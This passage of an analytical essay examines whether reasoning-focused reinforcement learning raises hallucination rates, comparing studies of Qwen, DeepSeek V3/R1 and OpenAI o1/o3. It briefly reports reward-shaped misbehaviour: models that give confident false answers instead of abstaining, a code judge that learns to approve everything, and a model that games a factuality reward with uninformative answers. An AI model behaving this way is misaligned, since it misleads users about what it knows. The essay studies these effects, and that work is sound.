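| Qwen2.5-14B: chat → distilled → further reinforcement learning | 1,136 → 102 → 103 | 6.0% → 5.7% → 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B: chat → distilled → further reinforcement learning | 2,492 → 76 → 63 | 5.3% → 7.3% → 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) → DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 480 → 81 | 21.4% → 29.7% |

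In both Qwen families, nearly all the non-answers disappeared with distillation, and further reinforcement learning changed little. The reasoning models correctly answered only 2% to 4% of the questions that chat models of the same size had declined.

These results don't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause. DeepSeek trained R1 with it, and the distilled models may have picked up R1's tendency to answer from the examples it generated. They were also down to only about 100 non-answers when the further training began, so that training could hardly have reduced the number much.

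Another possibility is that the distilled Qwen models never learned to decline questions, in which case reasoning training didn't remove that behavior. DeepSeek built them from Qwen's base models, which hadn't received the post-training given to Qwen's chat models.

That explanation doesn't work for every distilled model, though. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compares Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been instruction-tuned, with a version distilled from R1. The distilled version abstained on fewer of the reasoning questions that call for abstention. Letting it reason longer generally improved its accuracy but made it abstain even less.

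The prompt may also have affected Zeng and colleagues' results. It requested a "best guess" and a confidence score from every model, so a model that declined to answer did not fully follow the instruction. The reasoning models may have been better at following instructions as well as less cautious.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are closer to OpenAI's models in size and knowledge than the small Qwen models are. V3 is a chat model, and R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples of long reasoning, then trained it with reinforcement learning.

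R1 answers more SimpleQA questions correctly than V3. Zeng and colleagues measured a rise from 21.4% to 29.7%. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a smaller rise, from 23.8% to 28.5%, which is still about five standard errors.

R1 also declines much less often than V3, but that explains little of its gain in accuracy. V3 declined only 480 questions, and R1 was right on 11.4% of those it answered, so they added at most 55 correct answers. The gain on SimpleQA alone was about 360. Most of the improvement came from questions that both models attempted, where accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6%.

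*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figures to warn about "attempt inflation", where training turns non-answers into confident answers. The warning is sound, but the counts don't support the paper's claim that R1 improved largely by attempting more questions.

The share of false answers seems to have changed little. Zeng and colleagues don't report SimpleQA non-answers separately, but SimpleQA is by far the larger of their two tests and the harder one. If nearly all of V3's non-answers were on SimpleQA, each model answered roughly 68% to 70% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, and correct answers replaced non-answers almost one for one. From o1 to o3, by contrast, SimpleQA accuracy rose by 2 points and the hallucination rate by 7.

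As with GPT-4o and o1, the V3 chat model had its own post-training, so R1 didn't start from it. The result also differs for later versions. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models, found that the May 2025 version of R1 seemed to hallucinate slightly more than the March 2025 version of V3.

Most reasoning models in that evaluation declined about as often as their non-thinking counterparts. Claude Sonnet 4 declined about 15% of the time when it thought before answering and 7.7% when it didn't. A model can therefore learn to reason at length without declining less often.

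### Why two studies disagree about the same models

Yao and colleagues conclude that a full pipeline of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination. Li and Ng (2025) conclude in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, also circulated as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, that reinforcement learning increases it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* contrasts these results. Both groups tested V3 and R1, and much of the disagreement comes from their choice of tests.

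| Test | What the model has to do | V3 → R1, correct or truthful | GPT-4o → o1, correct or truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | Recall an obscure fact | 23.8% → 28.5% | Not tested |
| TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | Recall a trivia answer | 76.8% → 79.0% | Not tested |
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Avoid repeating a common falsehood | 53.0% → 45.2% | 59.0% → 62.4% |
| HaluEval-QA (Li and Ng) | Choose the correct one of two answers | 70.6% → 51.8% | 62.6% → 70.2% |
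| HalluQA (Li and Ng) | Answer truthfully in Chinese | 59.1% → 51.1% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

R1 recalls more facts than V3 but is worse at rejecting false claims. Longer reasoning could explain both results, because it gives a model more chances to retrieve the right answer or to reason its way to a wrong one. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and found that most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps.

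PersonQA asks for facts about people, so it is closer to SimpleQA than to Li and Ng's tests. The recall results are therefore more relevant for predicting o3's score.

The last column shows that o1 did better than GPT-4o on the tests where R1 did worse than V3. Reasoning training had different results at the two companies, so DeepSeek's results may not generalize.

The two groups also sort models differently. Four of Li and Ng's six pairs match a chat model with a model distilled from R1, which had no reinforcement learning for reasoning of its own. Yao and colleagues put such models in a separate category, where they too find lower accuracy on average. Their results for all three pipelines are:

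| Pipeline | Pairs of models | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on long reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| Distillation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |

Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so a false answer and an "I don't know" lowered a model's score equally. Some failures were neither, because models trained only with reinforcement learning sometimes repeated a flawed line of thought until they ran out of room to answer. This repetition appeared in 17.8% of the failed SimpleQA responses from one such model, DeepMath-Zero, and in 5.6% of those from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full pipeline.

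Lost knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the drops. DeepMath-Zero's parameters changed almost 300 times less on average than GLM-4-Z1-32B's, yet its TriviaQA accuracy fell by 20 points while GLM-4-Z1-32B's rose.

The evidence that the full pipeline helps is weaker than the table suggests. Outside DeepSeek, the SimpleQA gains were 1 point or less, and the smallest was about one standard error. For Qwen3-32B, Yao and colleagues compared the same model with its thinking mode on and off, which measures the effect of thinking, not training. They acknowledge that they compared released models and trained none themselves. Their three categories therefore also differ in developer, data and base model.

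They also report that models with incomplete pipelines lose the internal signals that would let a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) predict whether an answer is correct. But nine of the ten probe accuracies they list are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, probably because of a copying mistake, so the result is weak evidence.

Li and Ng's numbers also call for some caution. HaluEval-QA offers two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.6%, and the ordinary chat model of that size scored 38.4%. Lack of knowledge alone can't explain scores that far below chance. The models may often have failed to give a usable choice, or shared a bias toward the false answer.

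### How rewarding correct answers can teach false facts

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly and earns 1 point if it does. Under a simple training algorithm, the learning signal is zero whenever the model is wrong. The variance of that signal divided by the square of its average is

(1 − p) / p

This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right one time in a hundred. (The ratio grows for small p, not the variance itself, which Li and Ng describe as extremely high.) On hard questions, the model therefore learns from rare, large updates. If it always gives the same wrong answer, it never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it toward the right one.

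This explains why training might leave a false belief in place, but not why it would create one. Reinforcement learning can still improve factual recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used it to train models directly on factual questions, without a chain of thought, and their recall improved on questions outside the training set. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor extra thinking improved recall as much. The method failed when a model started with almost no correct answers, as on SimpleQA, because rewards were too rare.

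Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, show how training could add false beliefs. In their example, a model answering a question about Mount Everest reasons that the mountain is in Arizona, corrects itself, and gives the right answer. The reward depends only on that answer, but it makes the entire response more likely, including the false claim about Arizona.

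They trained six Qwen and Olmo models on factual questions and collected false statements from responses that had ended in a correct answer. They then turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and asked it at several points in training. For a false statement h that the model produced at step p of T, the memorization score is

average recall of h from step p + 1 to T − recall of h just before the update at step p

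Recall here means choosing the false statement from four options. It rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. This suggests that the reward caused the increase, because a general change in the model's confidence should have affected both sets.

On TriviaQA, models retained false statements they had retracted about as well as those they hadn't, with a difference of at most 0.18 points. The effect was strongest for the hardest questions. The models also became 7.23% less likely to abstain when a question concerned a false statement that training had rewarded.

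Accuracy still improved during training, by about 3 points on TriviaQA and 9 on QuALITY, a set of questions about articles and stories that the models had to learn. So a model can become more accurate overall while it learns particular falsehoods. On PersonQA, o3 was more accurate but also gave more false answers, although greater willingness to answer when unsure would produce the same pattern.

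The effect in this experiment is small compared with the 17-point gap between o1 and o3, and the two aren't directly comparable because choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the models became more likely to generate the false statements, but they did not convert this into a hallucination rate.

### Changing the reward

If the reward causes the problem, changing the reward should help even when the model is still trained with reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues tested this by replacing 10% of their math problems with unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. They kept the rest of the training the same.

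| Model | SelfAware questions declined, ordinary → modified training | MATH-500 accuracy, ordinary → modified training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |

The change carried over from math to factual questions, which the models had not been trained on. Accuracy fell only slightly on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, but by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

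Shi and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, though, so a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 100%. They also didn't test factual questions that have answers. The experiment therefore shows a large rise in non-answers, but not whether the models declined too often or what happens to correct and false answers on a test like PersonQA.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) measures both sides of this trade-off in a different task, judging whether code is correct or buggy. The experiment varied a ratio that reflects how strongly the reward favors a "buggy" verdict over approving the code. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter coding model after 100 training steps.

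| Reward ratio | Buggy code called buggy | Correct code called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

With a ratio just below 1, the model learned to approve everything. Training with a ratio of 2 led it to catch more bugs than before and lose only a point on correct code. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, behaved similarly. The same algorithm can produce a model that approves too many programs or one that rejects too many, depending on the reward. But these results concern code, and calling a program buggy isn't the same as admitting ignorance of a fact.

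The number of training steps also matters. With a ratio of 2, the share of bugs caught fell to 51% after 10 steps, then recovered. A researcher who stopped at step 10 would have drawn the opposite conclusion about that reward.

Li and Ng changed the reward differently, by splitting each response into sentences and checking each one against reference documents. A sentence scored 1 if the documents supported it, -1 if they contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. Training then discouraged false sentences even in responses with a correct final answer, the case Atmakuru and Goyal found harmful.

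With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, its accuracy on HaluEval-QA from 48.0% to 83.0%, and its score on grade-school math from 65.2% to 89.5%. A version trained on the same data with only the final-answer reward did worse on HaluEval-QA, so the added training data can't explain the whole improvement.

These experiments are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning generally causes hallucination. They support the narrower claim that a particular training recipe can cause it, since changing only the reward or only the training problems produced large differences in behavior.

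### Changing the KL penalty

A developer could also weaken the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its earlier version and can help preserve its tendency to decline to answer.

Atmakuru and Goyal did most of their training without the penalty, then compared it with training that used a coefficient of 0.001. The penalty reduced the memorization of false statements by only 0.52 points on average, so a penalty that weak doesn't prevent the problem. A stronger one might, but it would also limit what the model could learn.

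In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a weaker penalty lowered the hallucination rate instead of raising it. The reward depended on whether a check against retrieved documents found factual errors in a response. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers that contained few errors, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 kept the answers informative.

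Both results make sense if the penalty mainly restrains whatever the reward encourages. Weakening it should then increase false answers when the reward favors guessing, and reduce them when the reward punishes errors. Knowing that OpenAI had weakened the KL penalty for o3 would therefore not be enough to predict the effect on PersonQA.

Neither experiment isolates the penalty's effect on factual recall. Atmakuru and Goyal tracked false statements in multiple-choice form, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* weighed errors in longer answers against usefulness. Li and Ng kept the coefficient at 0.001 throughout. A proper test would vary only the penalty and report correct answers, false answers and non-answers on the same factual questions.

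### What carries over to o3

The link between reward and behavior probably holds for OpenAI's models too, since nothing suggests that it is specific to Qwen or Llama. But OpenAI hasn't published o3's reward scheme or training tasks, or said whether later training restored some caution.

OpenAI's first reasoning models are the best reason to doubt Chowdhury's hypothesis. o1 declined to answer more often than GPT-4o on both PersonQA and SimpleQA, while DeepSeek's R1 declined less often than V3. OpenAI must have trained its models differently from DeepSeek, perhaps by rewarding non-answers or by adding more safety training after the reasoning stage. The hypothesis can still be right about o3, but only if OpenAI changed that part of its training or if much more reinforcement learning overwhelmed its effect.

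The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen models in Zeng and colleagues' study answered only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA correctly. When such a model stops declining to answer, nearly every new answer is false. By contrast, 41% of o3's net extra answers on PersonQA were correct. The larger DeepSeek models also gained accuracy where the small ones didn't, which is another reason not to estimate o3's hallucination rate from small models' results.

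The training data also matters, because a model memorizes false statements, as in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiment, only if it is trained on factual questions. The tasks with known answers that OpenAI used for its deep research tool involved web search. A model that looks facts up may make fewer false statements while it reasons, and so have fewer to memorize.

Most of the experiments compare a reasoning model with a chat or base model, and none closely resembles the step from one reasoning model to the next, as from o1 to o3. The further training of the distilled Qwen models comes closer, but those models already answered almost every question. Researchers could come closer still by starting with an open-weight reasoning model that declines about a third of factual questions. They could train copies of it for much longer, with and without a reward for declining, and test them at regular intervals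 with the same prompt and no web search.
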